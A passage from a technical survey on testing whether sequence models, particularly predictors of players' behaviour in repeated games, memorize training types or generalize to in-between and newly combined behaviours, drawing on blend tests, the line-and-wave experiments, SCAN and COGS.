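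So a report should give the two absolute distances alongside the relative one, and leave the relative one unclamped. It should also use histories on which the predictors disagree, because the formula divides by zero at 5 of 10, and small errors in the model change the result greatly when the two forecasts are almost the same.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) raised a further problem, that predictors with different beliefs can make the same forecast. After the 5 of 10 record, for example, both predictors give cooperation in the next round a probability of 0.5. But the memorizing predictor considers rates of 10% and 90% equally likely, while the generalizing predictor considers rates near 50% most likely. These beliefs lead to different forecasts for two rounds together. The memorizing predictor gives two cooperations in a row a probability of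 0.41, and the generalizing predictor gives 0.27.

Aswadi and colleagues used such differences by having the model continue a record many times and computing the rate in each completed sequence. The spread of those rates approximates the model's implicit posterior for the player's rate. They tested this on a transformer trained on coins of every bias, which corresponds to the uniform prior in the two-type example. Given 5 heads in 32 tosses, its continuations closely matched the exact posterior. In regression with eight training tasks, when the data came from unfamiliar tasks, the continuations matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transformer was really doing something else or the method's mathematical conditions had failed.

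### Urns, regression and classification

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks.

The urn setting is the closest to predicting behaviour. An urn holds balls of $m$ kinds in fixed proportions, and the model sees draws from one urn, with replacement, and predicts the next. An urn with two kinds of ball is exactly a player who cooperates at a fixed random rate. The memorizing predictor works out which training urns could have produced the draws. With $n_k$ balls of kind $k$ among $C$ draws, the generalizing predictor gives that kind a probability of

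$$\frac{n_k + 1}{C + m}$$

The version of this formula in the appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues is wrong because its denominator is $C$ alone, which makes the probabilities add up to more than 1. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) studied the same setting in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* and gave the correct version. Rabinowitz and colleagues had already checked their behaviour predictor, ToMnet, against a similar formula, whose forecast depends only on the agent's species and how often the agent has taken each of five actions.

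The regression setting follows Raventós and colleagues. In the classification setting, the model receives a list of labelled items and must label one more, a noisy copy of an item in the list. The memorizing predictor outputs the label the item had in training, without using the list. The generalizing predictor copies the label of the matching item in the list, so it also works for items that were not in the training data.

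In all three settings, the transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other, with a fairly narrow transition between the two. Increasing the number of training tasks moved them towards generalizing. When a model trained for longer on a moderate number of tasks, it first came close to the generalizing predictor, then drifted to the memorizing one and got worse at new tasks. Other researchers had seen this shift too and call it transience. Wider networks also memorized more.

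Researchers disagree about what happens when models train for very long on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of their small transformers, and above the threshold the distance to ridge regression kept shrinking. Wurgaft and colleagues argued that such models would eventually memorize, because in their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks the relative distance kept rising towards the memorizing end. But their plots show that the absolute distance to both predictors was falling. A model on the line between the two predictors could not approach both at once, so these models were off the line, where the relative distance is hard to interpret. I take the Wurgaft result as a reason to doubt that generalizing is permanent, though it doesn't contradict what Raventós and colleagues measured.

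### Why a network would generalize at all

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. The generalizing predictor is a short rule whatever the number of tasks. They treat training as if it gradually updated the odds between the two, after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks:

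$$\log \frac{p(M)}{p(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks, and $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ represents how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalizing. The loss term grows with training and eventually outweighs the complexity term. This takes longer with more tasks because there is more to store. The model's forecast is a blend of $M$ and $G$, weighted by these odds.

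They fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in each configuration, then checked the formula on combinations of number of tasks and training time they had left out of the fit. The predicted odds correlated at 0.98 or more with the relative distances measured in the transformers.

Nobody can compute true complexity, so they used the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. This didn't work in three of the classification configurations, so they multiplied the generalizing predictor's size by five. With a constant learning rate, some models also stalled before reaching the memorizing predictor, which the formula doesn't predict. They fitted the formula to sequences from training tasks, so it's still unclear how well it describes forecasts for new types.

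Cagnetta and Christensen reached a similar picture for the urns without fitting any constants. With $D$ urns, $K$ kinds of ball and $N$ training sequences of length $T$, an ideal learner's average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is roughly

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

Memorizing becomes possible once the training observations far outnumber the proportions to be learned. The amount of data needed to learn the generalizing rule doesn't depend on the number of urns, so with enough urns, generalizing becomes possible first. Their transformers followed these scales closely. One trained on 32 urns with 64 kinds of ball matched the memorizing predictor on familiar urns but did worse than uniform guessing on new ones, much as the memorizing predictor does with the 60% player.

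For two players and two actions, the formula gives an excess of 1/(*NT*). With ten games of 100 rounds, an ideal learner would do only about 0.001 nats worse than the memorizing predictor. A real network needs more data than that, but little prevents a behaviour predictor trained on a handful of types from memorizing them.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a rival explanation, in which a model appears to generalize when it has only partly learned to memorize. They studied kernel machines, simple learners whose features stay fixed during training, on the regression task. These first learn the simple parts of the memorizing predictor, which depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks. At that stage, their predictions are close to those of ridge regression. They later learn the finer parts, which pull predictions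 towards particular training tasks.

Something similar happens in the two-type example if a learner can only fit a straight line from the share of cooperation to its forecast, using the line with the lowest squared error on the two training types. After a player cooperates in 6 of 10 rounds, it forecasts 0.59, almost the same as the generalizing predictor's 0.58. Its training data included no players between 10% and 90%, and it makes this forecast only because it is too simple to represent the sharp switch from one type to the other.

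If Turnbull and Simon are right, the number of tasks matters less than how they are distributed. In one test, a network with fixed random features trained on only four regression tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that their average and spread matched those of the wider family. It predicted new tasks almost perfectly and still hadn't memorized after a billion samples. In another test, a transformer trained on 256 tasks arranged to remove asymmetry and unusually heavy or light tails kept generalizing throughout training, while one trained on 256 ordinary random tasks later memorized. These results are hard to reconcile with an account based only on how much a model must store, at least if the number of tasks measures that.

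In all of these accounts, a model can pass through a generalizing stage before it memorizes. They differ on how long the stage lasts, and nobody has settled this for records of behaviour. A tester should therefore measure which predictor the model resembles instead of inferring it from the number of types.

### When no formula exists

Most behaviour is more complicated than a fixed rate, so the integral for the generalizing predictor has no closed-form solution. The memorizing predictor can usually still be computed. If the training types are bots with known code, the tester can run each bot along the record, multiply the probabilities it gave to the observed actions and use the products as weights. A bot with no randomness gets a weight of zero after one action it would not have taken, so it helps to add a small error rate to each bot.

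One can approximate the generalizing predictor by drawing many types from the assumed family and treating them all as training types. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on how the draws cover the family. With nine rates from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, the forecast at 6 of 10 is 0.58, which is correct to two decimals. At 50 of 50, the forecast is 0.90 when the right answer is 0.98, because no draw exceeds 90%. The approximation then behaves like the memorizing predictor on the record that matters for extrapolation, so the tester should check it on a simple case with a known answer and repeat it with more draws.

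With many parameters, random draws rarely land near types that fit the record. Statisticians then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through the plausible types, or faster methods that approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) compares several of these methods with a transformer trained for the same task. In one scenario with 17 real data sets, their average accuracies all fell between 0.686 and 0.700, while TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from small tables, reached 0.862. Close agreement between approximations therefore doesn't show that their shared assumptions give the best forecasts. According to the summary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the trained transformers often stayed close to the standard methods even when the test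 data differed from the training data.

A trained network can also serve as the reference. Raventós and colleagues trained some transformers on a fresh task for every sequence, which left no pool of tasks to memorize, and compared them with transformers trained on a pool. The same method works for any family of players that one can simulate. But a trained reference has its own errors. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), eight-layer networks matched the ideal predictor for one kind of structured sequence but two-layer networks did not, and longer training still improved the eight-layer ones. If a model differs from such a reference, either could be wrong. This is why *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) recommends tasks with an exact posterior, where the tester can compare the model with Bayes' rule one prediction at a time.

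When the players are people, the tester has to guess the family. If the tester has already fitted a simple model to each training player for labelling, the fitted players can serve as the memorizing predictor's types, and a smooth distribution over them can serve as the generalizing predictor's prior. If people do something the family leaves out, such as reacting to the partner's last move, both reference predictors will be wrong, and a longer record won't fix them. *Learning Source Structure* distinguishes this mistake, which adds a loss that never goes away, from the milder one of choosing too wide a family, which adds loss while the predictor learns what it could have assumed.

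More than two references can help. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Two memorize and two generalize, and in each pair one predictor tracks only how often each symbol occurs, while the other also tracks which symbol tends to follow which. On sequences from training sources, the generalizing predictor that tracks transitions needed about 10,000 symbols to become comparable to its memorizing counterpart. A 100-round game is much shorter, but with only two actions it also has fewer transitions to learn. If a player reacts to the last round, a tester who calculated only the two frequency-based references could find the model's predictions far from both and not know that the model had learned the transitions.

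## Testing behaviours that lie between the known types

A blend test presents the model with players who mix two trained types in known proportions and checks whether its forecasts follow those proportions. The player who cooperates 60% of the time is one such blend. The test is easy to run, but a forecast between two types can have several causes, so most of the effort goes into comparisons that distinguish those causes.

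### Building a blend test

Take the 10% and 90% types again, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the cooperative one. In each round, the blended player acts like the 90% type with probability $\lambda$ and like the 10% type otherwise, so the player's cooperation rate is

$$0.9\lambda + 0.1(1-\lambda)$$

A weight of 0.625 gives the 60% player. The tester raises $\lambda$ in steps from 0 to 1, generates many records at each step and notes the model's forecast after each record. The memorizing and generalizing predictors (with a uniform prior over rates) trace different shapes. These are their forecasts after a typical record of 100 rounds:

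| Weight on the 90% type | Player's true rate | Memorizing forecast | Generalizing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Usually about 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.625 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The values in the memorizing column form a step, while those in the generalizing column form a nearly straight line. A test with only one blend could miss this difference, so it is worth varying the weight.

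Other trained models make useful comparisons, especially when the types are too complicated for exact formulas. One comparison uses two models, each trained on only one of the two types. If the main model's forecasts for a blend match those of one of these models, the main model is treating the blend as that type. Another comparison uses a model with the same design and total amount of training data as the main model, but with some blends included in training. If this model can predict the blends and the main model can't, the network is capable of predicting them and the records are long enough, so the main model's failure comes from what it was trained on.

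### Mixing across sequences and blending within one

"Mixture" has two meanings here. A model trained on two types sees a mixture across sequences, because each sequence comes entirely from one type. Genewein and colleagues used this kind of mixture when they drew one of two coins and tossed it for the whole sequence. A blended player instead mixes the types within a single sequence.

Group averages can't distinguish a mixture of known types from a type that lies between them. If 62.5% of a group cooperate 90% of the time and the rest cooperate 10% of the time, the group's average cooperation rate is 60%, the same as in a group where everyone cooperates 60% of the time.

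Averaging the model's forecasts hides the difference too. Suppose both predictors read five rounds from each of many 60% players. The memorizing predictor's average forecast is 0.64 and the generalizing predictor's is 0.57, so both look about right. But their forecasts for individual players are very different. After ten rounds, the memorizing predictor gives about 0.9 for 63% of these players, 0.5 for 20% and about 0.1 for the other 17%. The tester should therefore plot each player's forecasts separately and include long records.

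A sequence can also blend the types in more than one way. A player might follow the 90% type for 50 rounds and then the 10% type for 50 more. After 50 cooperations in 100 rounds, both ideal predictors would forecast 0.50 for the next round, although the player's current rate is 10%. Neither allows for a player who changes, so a model's failure on this player is little evidence about how it handles in-between rates. A first test should mix the types afresh in every round and leave switching for a separate test.

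Large language models can respond to a mixture of tasks within one prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) tested prompts containing 20 examples of each of several tasks, in random order. The tasks included giving the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks, but didn't split it evenly. A model can therefore give weight to several known types within one sequence without matching the proportions of the examples.

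### The line and the wave

The best-known blend test, from Google DeepMind, uses mathematical functions instead of players. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, 12 layers and 8 attention heads on about a billion sequences. As in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each sequence came from a single function, and the transformer used earlier examples to predict the function's output for a new input.

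The first test used two classes of linear function of 20 inputs. In the dense class, all 20 coefficients were non-zero, and in the sparse class only two were. The transformer received 16 examples, which is too few to determine 20 coefficients, so assuming that only two are non-zero helps greatly on sparse functions but hurts on dense ones. Transformers trained on one class did badly on the other. A transformer trained on equal shares of both did about as well on each class as one trained on that class alone, so its choice between the two classes was close to optimal.

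*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) confirms this with exact formulas. A transformer trained on an even mixture of two task families matched the ideal predictor for that mixture almost perfectly, and the extra error from not knowing the family soon faded.

The network had to be large enough to choose well. On sparse functions, versions with 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters did clearly worse than the full-sized one. A tester should therefore check that the model can tell the trained types apart before drawing conclusions from its results on blends.

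Yadlowsky and colleagues then varied the number of non-zero coefficients over the whole range. The mixed transformer performed about as well as the specialists throughout. For very sparse or very dense functions, its predictions were almost identical to those of the matching specialist. For functions with about 3 to 7 non-zero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists.

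The transformer seemed to have a general ability to blend function classes. It predicted functions with four non-zero coefficients reasonably well, although it had never trained on any, and it wasn't copying either specialist. If it could combine two classes from its training, it might be able to combine any two.

One study trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input, and it predicted both well. The study then tested the model on weighted sums of a line and a wave, with varying weights. The model's predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but erratic and unsupported by the examples when both contributed substantially. Models trained on only lines or only waves also failed on these sums, although the lines-only model drew roughly the best-fitting line.

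The difference probably lies in what the classes already contained. A linear function with four non-zero coefficients is still a linear function, and the dense class covers it, if only as a very unusual member. The average of two linear guesses is also linear, so hedging between the classes gives a sensible answer. A line plus a wave belongs to neither class, and hedging doesn't produce it. Suppose the true function is

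$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}ax + \tfrac{1}{2}b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

With many inputs spread evenly around zero, the best-fitting line is $\tfrac{1}{2}ax$ and the best-fitting wave of the right frequency is $\tfrac{1}{2}b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$. The correct answer is their sum, but a predictor that assigns equal probability to the two classes outputs their average, which is half the correct value at every input. No other weighting gives the correct answer either, because each part needs a weight of 1 and the weights must sum to 1.

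Functions can be blended by adding their values, but cooperation and defection can't be added, so blending players means averaging their probabilities of making each move. A predictor that has not yet identified the player also averages these probabilities, and with the right weights it can match a blended player exactly for a round or two. An uncertainty average is therefore harder to detect in behaviour than in the line-and-wave test, and the tester has to check whether the forecast stays the same as the record grows.

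Yadlowsky and colleagues also used a measure that carries over to behaviour. Let $m$ be the mixed model's predictions and $A$ and $B$ those of the two specialists. They divided the mean squared difference between $m$ and each specialist by the mean squared difference between the specialists:

$$D_A = \frac{\overline{(m-A)^2}}{\overline{(A-B)^2}}, \qquad D_B = \frac{\overline{(m-B)^2}}{\overline{(A-B)^2}}$$

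If the model always gives the plain average of the specialists, $D_A$ and $D_B$ are both 0.25. If it copies one specialist on half the records and the other on the rest, both are about 0.5. Any weighted average of the two, even with weights that change from record to record, keeps $D_A + D_B$ at or below 1. A total above 1 therefore rules out both copying and averaging, but a total below 1 doesn't prove either, because a model that really fits the in-between behaviour can also lie between the specialists.

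### Waves that are too fast or too slow

The last test in the same work used waves with extreme frequencies instead of blends. Yadlowsky and colleagues drew the frequencies of their training waves from a gamma distribution with an average of 1. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a probability of less than one in ten million, so fewer than 100 of the billion training sequences should have had one.

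The transformer's predictions were adequate at frequencies that were uncommon in training, but became far worse at frequencies that training had hardly included. A wave of frequency 6 follows the same formula as a wave of frequency 1, with only one parameter changed. Training on part of that parameter's range did not teach the transformer to use the formula across the whole range.

The two failures may not carry over to models of behaviour, because these transformers read and predicted continuous numbers, while most behaviour predictors read discrete actions. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that sorted the numbers into bins and treated each bin as a symbol, as a language model would, but they couldn't get its training loss to fall much.

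### What later tests changed

The main repeat of the blend test found the same failure and a cheap remedy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one transformer on five waves, $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$, each with a varying height. For a second transformer, they replaced $\sin 3x$ with sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. Both had the same amount of training and the same number of function classes. These are their mean squared errors after 31 to 40 examples, next to random guessing:

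| Test functions | Trained without blends | Trained on one blend | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| $\cos x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

On blends of pairs that neither transformer had trained on, the average error was 0.051 for the first transformer, which trained without blends, and 0.0017 for the second, whose training included one blended pair. So the network could represent blends, and the examples contained enough information to fit them, but the first transformer hadn't learned to do so from the separate waves.

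The first transformer did better on the blend of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the two functions are very similar. Their sum is also a single wave with a shifted starting point, so it is closer to the training data than the other blends. For products of two waves, training on four products helped more than training on one.

If a model has trained on even one blend of the known types, its success on other blends doesn't show that it could have predicted them from the pure types alone. With simulated players, the tester can keep blends out of the training data. Records of people probably already include many blends, so a model trained on those records may pass a blend test that a model trained on two bots would fail.

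Models that fail on new functions don't always fail erratically. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a transformer on linear functions, quadratic functions and the outputs of small neural networks. On four new kinds of function, including sums of a linear and a quadratic part, it did about as well as the best of three models trained on one class each. The best of the three was always the one trained on small neural networks. Such networks can approximate many shapes, which may be why the transformer handled these blends better than the line and the wave.

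"Nearest type" in a blend test should therefore mean the trained type that best predicts the record, which may not be the one with the closest parameters. Wang and colleagues also found that, given enough examples from a new class, a specialist made about the same errors as an ordinary model of the specialist's own class fitted to those examples. The linear and quadratic specialists even reproduced the spike in error that linear regression shows when the number of examples equals the number of coefficients. A tester can check whether a predictor's mistakes on blended players have the same pattern as the mistakes of one trained type's rule. Such a match is better evidence of picking than a similar average score.

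The failures above occurred in models trained on a few kinds of function. None of these tests varied the number of types very far, though that number can affect the result. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues failed midway between two regression tasks after training on a small pool of tasks, but succeeded after training on a large one. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift as the training tasks became more diverse.

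Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer a way to distinguish averaging from fitting by examining a network's internal activity. They trained small transformers on biased dice, regressions and sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. For each training type, they averaged this activity over long sequences and subtracted the average over all types to get a direction they call a task vector. On familiar types, the activity was close to a weighted average of these vectors, and the weights tracked the Bayesian posterior, so the network was averaging over its uncertainty about the type. When the network predicted new types well, it relied on activity almost at right angles to all the task vectors. This activity appeared only when training had included enough types.

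The method would be weakest in the simplest case, where two types differ only in their rate, because they define a single line of activity that has room for every rate between them. Yan and colleagues prove that a network needs room beyond the task vectors only when the new behaviour varies in many more ways than those vectors can express. A network could therefore fit the 60% player without leaving the line, and the tester would still need long records.

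### Species of agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested, on actual behaviour, whether their ToMnet predictor selects between the types it was trained on. They gave each simulated agent fixed probabilities for five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. The near-deterministic species, whose agents nearly always repeat one action, had $\alpha = 0.01$, and the erratic species had $\alpha = 3$. They sampled 1,000 agents from each species for training.

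They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's true probabilities and the forecast, which is the extra loss compared with knowing the true probabilities. They plotted the networks' values alongside those of an ideal observer who knows the training species. After one observed move, the ideal observer's average divergences, in nats, work out as follows:

| Observer's training species | Tested on near-deterministic agents | Tested on erratic agents |
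|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic ($\alpha = 0.01$) | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Erratic ($\alpha = 3$) | 1.33 | 0.12 |

Expecting too much regularity hurts prediction more than expecting too little. The observer trained on near-deterministic agents loses 2.02 nats on the erratic ones, while giving all five actions equal probability would lose only 0.12.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a network on both species. It learned to separate the two kinds of agent and adjusted its forecasts to the kind it was given. An ideal observer of both species, starting from even odds, needs only a few moves to tell them apart. Two moves that differ make the erratic species about 20 times as likely as the other, and five identical moves make the near-deterministic species about 100 times as likely.

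This is a mixture across sequences, since every agent belongs to one species. But each species contains a range of individuals, which makes in-between players easier to handle than in the two-type example. Suppose an agent goes left 80% of the time and up 20% of the time, which is unusual for either species. After four moves left and one up, the ideal observer of both species gives left a probability of only 0.52. After 40 left and 10 up, it gives 0.80, which is correct. The longer record corrects the prediction because the agent, though unusual, is a possible member of a trained species, unlike the 60% player in the two-type example. Before running a blend test, it therefore helps to check whether one of the trained types is broad enough to include the blend.

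### Averaging two cues

A forecast can also fall between two others because the model combines two kinds of evidence about the same sequence, even without any uncertainty about types. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied what language models predict after a surprising word, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared recurrent networks and transformers, on English, Finnish, Chinese and artificial languages, with two simple predictors. The local predictor uses only the last word, and the global predictor uses everything before it.

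Either the local or the global predictor was a good approximation in each language, and a combination of the two was usually better. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities, each raised to a power, worked slightly better than averaging them:

$$p \propto p_{\text{global}}^{\lambda_1} \cdot p_{\text{local}}^{\lambda_2}$$

With powers that add up to 1, the best fit for English gave the two predictors about equal weight, while the best fits for Finnish and Chinese gave more weight to the global one. In several cases, the formula predicted the network almost as well as a second network trained on the same data did, which is about the best one could hope for. These results slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, because Bau and Andreas chose the powers that worked best on the test examples. They also proved that some models much simpler than these networks should behave this way, but the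 guarantee is loose.

The same conflict arises in games when a player defects after cooperating for 50 rounds, because the last move suggests defection while the earlier moves suggest cooperation. A predictor that forecasts 60% cooperation may be combining those two cues rather than inferring that the player cooperates 60% of the time. The tester can check for this by comparing forecasts for records with the same number of cooperations but different last moves. For players with fixed random rates, the order shouldn't matter.

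Multiplying probabilities also weakens an earlier safeguard, because a model trained on rates of 10% and 90% can then forecast above 90% without extrapolating from the player's behaviour. If two cues each suggest 90% cooperation and the model multiplies them at full weight, it forecasts 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. A forecast above the highest trained rate is good evidence against averaging, but the tester still has to check that it follows the player's true rate.

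### Reading the results

The table assumes that the model already predicts the trained types well and that the tester has both short and long records at each blending weight. The tester needs long records to tell an average from a fit, and short records to tell an average from a model that always picks one type.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Each forecast is close to one trained type even on short, ambiguous records. As the blending weight rises, forecasts jump from one type to the other. Errors resemble those of a single-type model. | Nearest type |
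| Forecasts lie between the types on short or evenly balanced records, then move to one type as the evidence builds up. They stay close to the memorizing predictor's throughout. | Uncertainty average |
| On long records, each player's forecast settles near that player's own rate and stays there, whatever the last move was. The error is close to that of the model trained on blends and lower than that of either single-type model. | Real in-between fit |
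| Forecasts vary widely between similar records and match neither the single-type models nor any average of them. The model trained on blends does well on the same records. | Erratic output, caused by gaps in the training data |

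## Testing new combinations of known behaviours

Some players are new only because they combine familiar parts for the first time. If the training types are the cooperator, the defector and the reciprocator, the contrarian, at (0.1, 0.9), is one example. A blend test doesn't cover this player, because no weighted average of those types produces it. An ordinary held-out test doesn't either, because the combination has a probability of zero, or close to it, under the training data, and the test sample comes from the same source. With ten options for each of six features, there are a million possible combinations, and any data set will lack most of them.

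### Building the split

The simplest design crosses behaviours with contexts. Suppose that players follow one of four rules (the contrarian is now a training type too) and play one of four games, and that each record names the game. The tester trains on twelve of the sixteen pairings and keeps back the other four:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Test | Train | Train | Train |
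| Defector | Train | Test | Train | Train |
| Reciprocator | Train | Train | Test | Train |
| Contrarian | Train | Train | Train | Test |

If all the training cells hold the same number of records, and all the test cells do too, each rule and each game makes up a quarter of both sets. A lower test score then can't be due to a rule or a game being rarer in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measure any remaining mismatch with

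$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

where $T_j$ is the part in position $j$ (here the rule, then the game), $k$ is the number of positions and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 for this grid. In their experiments, accuracy on new combinations fell steadily as it rose.

The two reference predictors also work here. The memorizing predictor treats each training pairing as a type, so in game 3 it allows only cooperators, defectors and contrarians. Suppose a reciprocator in game 3 has copied the partner ten times in a row, five times with a cooperation and five times with a defection. The cooperator and defector types fit this record equally well, so the memorizing predictor gives a 0.50 probability of cooperation whatever the partner just did. A predictor that allows every rule in every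 game gives 0.90 after the partner cooperates and 0.10 after the partner defects. With a longer record, the memorizing predictor settles on the cooperator or the defector, depending on which move the player has made more often, and its forecast still doesn't depend on the partner's last move.

Including every part in training isn't enough. If cooperators and defectors played only games 1 and 2, and reciprocators and contrarians only games 3 and 4, the data would not show how a rule carries over from one pair of games to the other. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, require "connected support", meaning that no group of parts occurs only in isolation from the rest. They prove that without it, several different systems can fit the same training data, at least for the tasks they studied.

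### SCAN and the word "jump"

The best-known recombination test is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simple English that Lake and Baroni built for *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means two jumps, and "jump left" means a left turn and then a jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 designs on part of the data and counted a test answer as correct only if every action was right.

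| Commands kept out of training | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |

The length split goes beyond the trained range, so it isn't purely a test of recombination. The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. In both cases, the network was trained on the command alone and on other commands in every kind of combination. But the left-turn action was also part of the correct output for many other training commands, such as "walk left", while the jump action occurred only with the single word "jump".

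The network needed more varied examples of "jump", not more of them, since "jump" on its own already made up about 10% of the training examples. When Lake and Baroni added 8, 16 or 32 different combinations containing "jump", accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, 77.8% and 88.4%. A reciprocator who appears in only one game presents the same problem, however many records of that player there are.

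A model with a high score can still make strange errors. One network that did well on the "turn left" split carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Reporting accuracy for each held-out combination as well as the average can make such errors easier to find.

Small networks trained on the original split still fail. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports zero accuracy on "jump" for two-layer transformers under every tested schedule for penalising large weights. But different training data can remove the failure. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a system called MIRAGE reached 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) cites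 earlier work by Patel and colleagues, in which adding more verbs to SCAN let networks generalize to "jump". SCAN has only four such verbs, so the original failure is better evidence about training on a tiny vocabulary than about what neural networks can learn.

### More data or more varied data

Moisio and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly on COGS, a task in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, but in the test they appear as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". A transformer trained on the original data got 0% of these test sentences right.

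Adding a different kind of phrase, as in "a man painting the spaceship", to both subjects and objects raised accuracy to 32.0%, though accuracy varied widely between training runs. Adding it only to subjects gave 0.2%. The new phrase seems to help because it occurs in both positions, which gives the model evidence that whatever can be an object can also be a subject. In the grid, cooperators provide the same kind of evidence about the reciprocator, because they appear in game 3 and also in games where reciprocators appear.

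Results on scaling up training data are mixed. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two properties, such as colour and shape, while controlling which pairs the classifiers saw. With three values for each property and one training pair per value, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones after the number of images was quadrupled. When training covered more than three quarters of the pairs, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most data sets.

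Redhardt and colleagues were more optimistic. They built large families of tasks, each combining a few modules from a common pool, and trained plain feed-forward networks on some of the tasks. The number of training tasks needed to generalize grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and with enough data, larger networks generalized better. They found the same pattern in a setting closer to behaviour, where the tasks were policies for grid-world agents with combined preferences. Generalization dropped noticeably when some modules seldom appeared in training, but not when a few were very common.

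The two results probably differ because the families differ in size. Three quarters of a small grid may contain fewer examples of how parts combine than a small fraction of a family with thousands of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also usually gave the network the list of modules that made up the task, while an image classifier has to discover the properties. This difference in input can't be the whole explanation, because their networks still did well ($R^2$ of 0.97) when they had to infer the task from examples, as a behaviour predictor does.

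Making a model larger doesn't reliably help it handle new combinations. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable gain on new combinations in visual puzzles when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. If a behaviour predictor fails on the grid, adding new pairings to its training data is a better first remedy than adding more records of the pairings it already has.

### Combinations that only look new

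A combination that is absent from training can still require nothing new. Pruthi and colleagues had small transformers apply sequences of functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, to six-letter strings. "Direct" models gave only the final answer, while "step-by-step" models also wrote down each intermediate result.

When every function was a random substitution of letters, practically every sequence of functions did something different. On these functions, the direct models scored 0% on unseen sequences, even sequences of two, while the step-by-step models were almost perfect. The direct models did much better with functions like sorting and keeping vowels, but many of the unseen sequences gave the same output as a training sequence. Pruthi and colleagues then controlled this overlap, and accuracy rose from 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training to 70% when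 all of them did.

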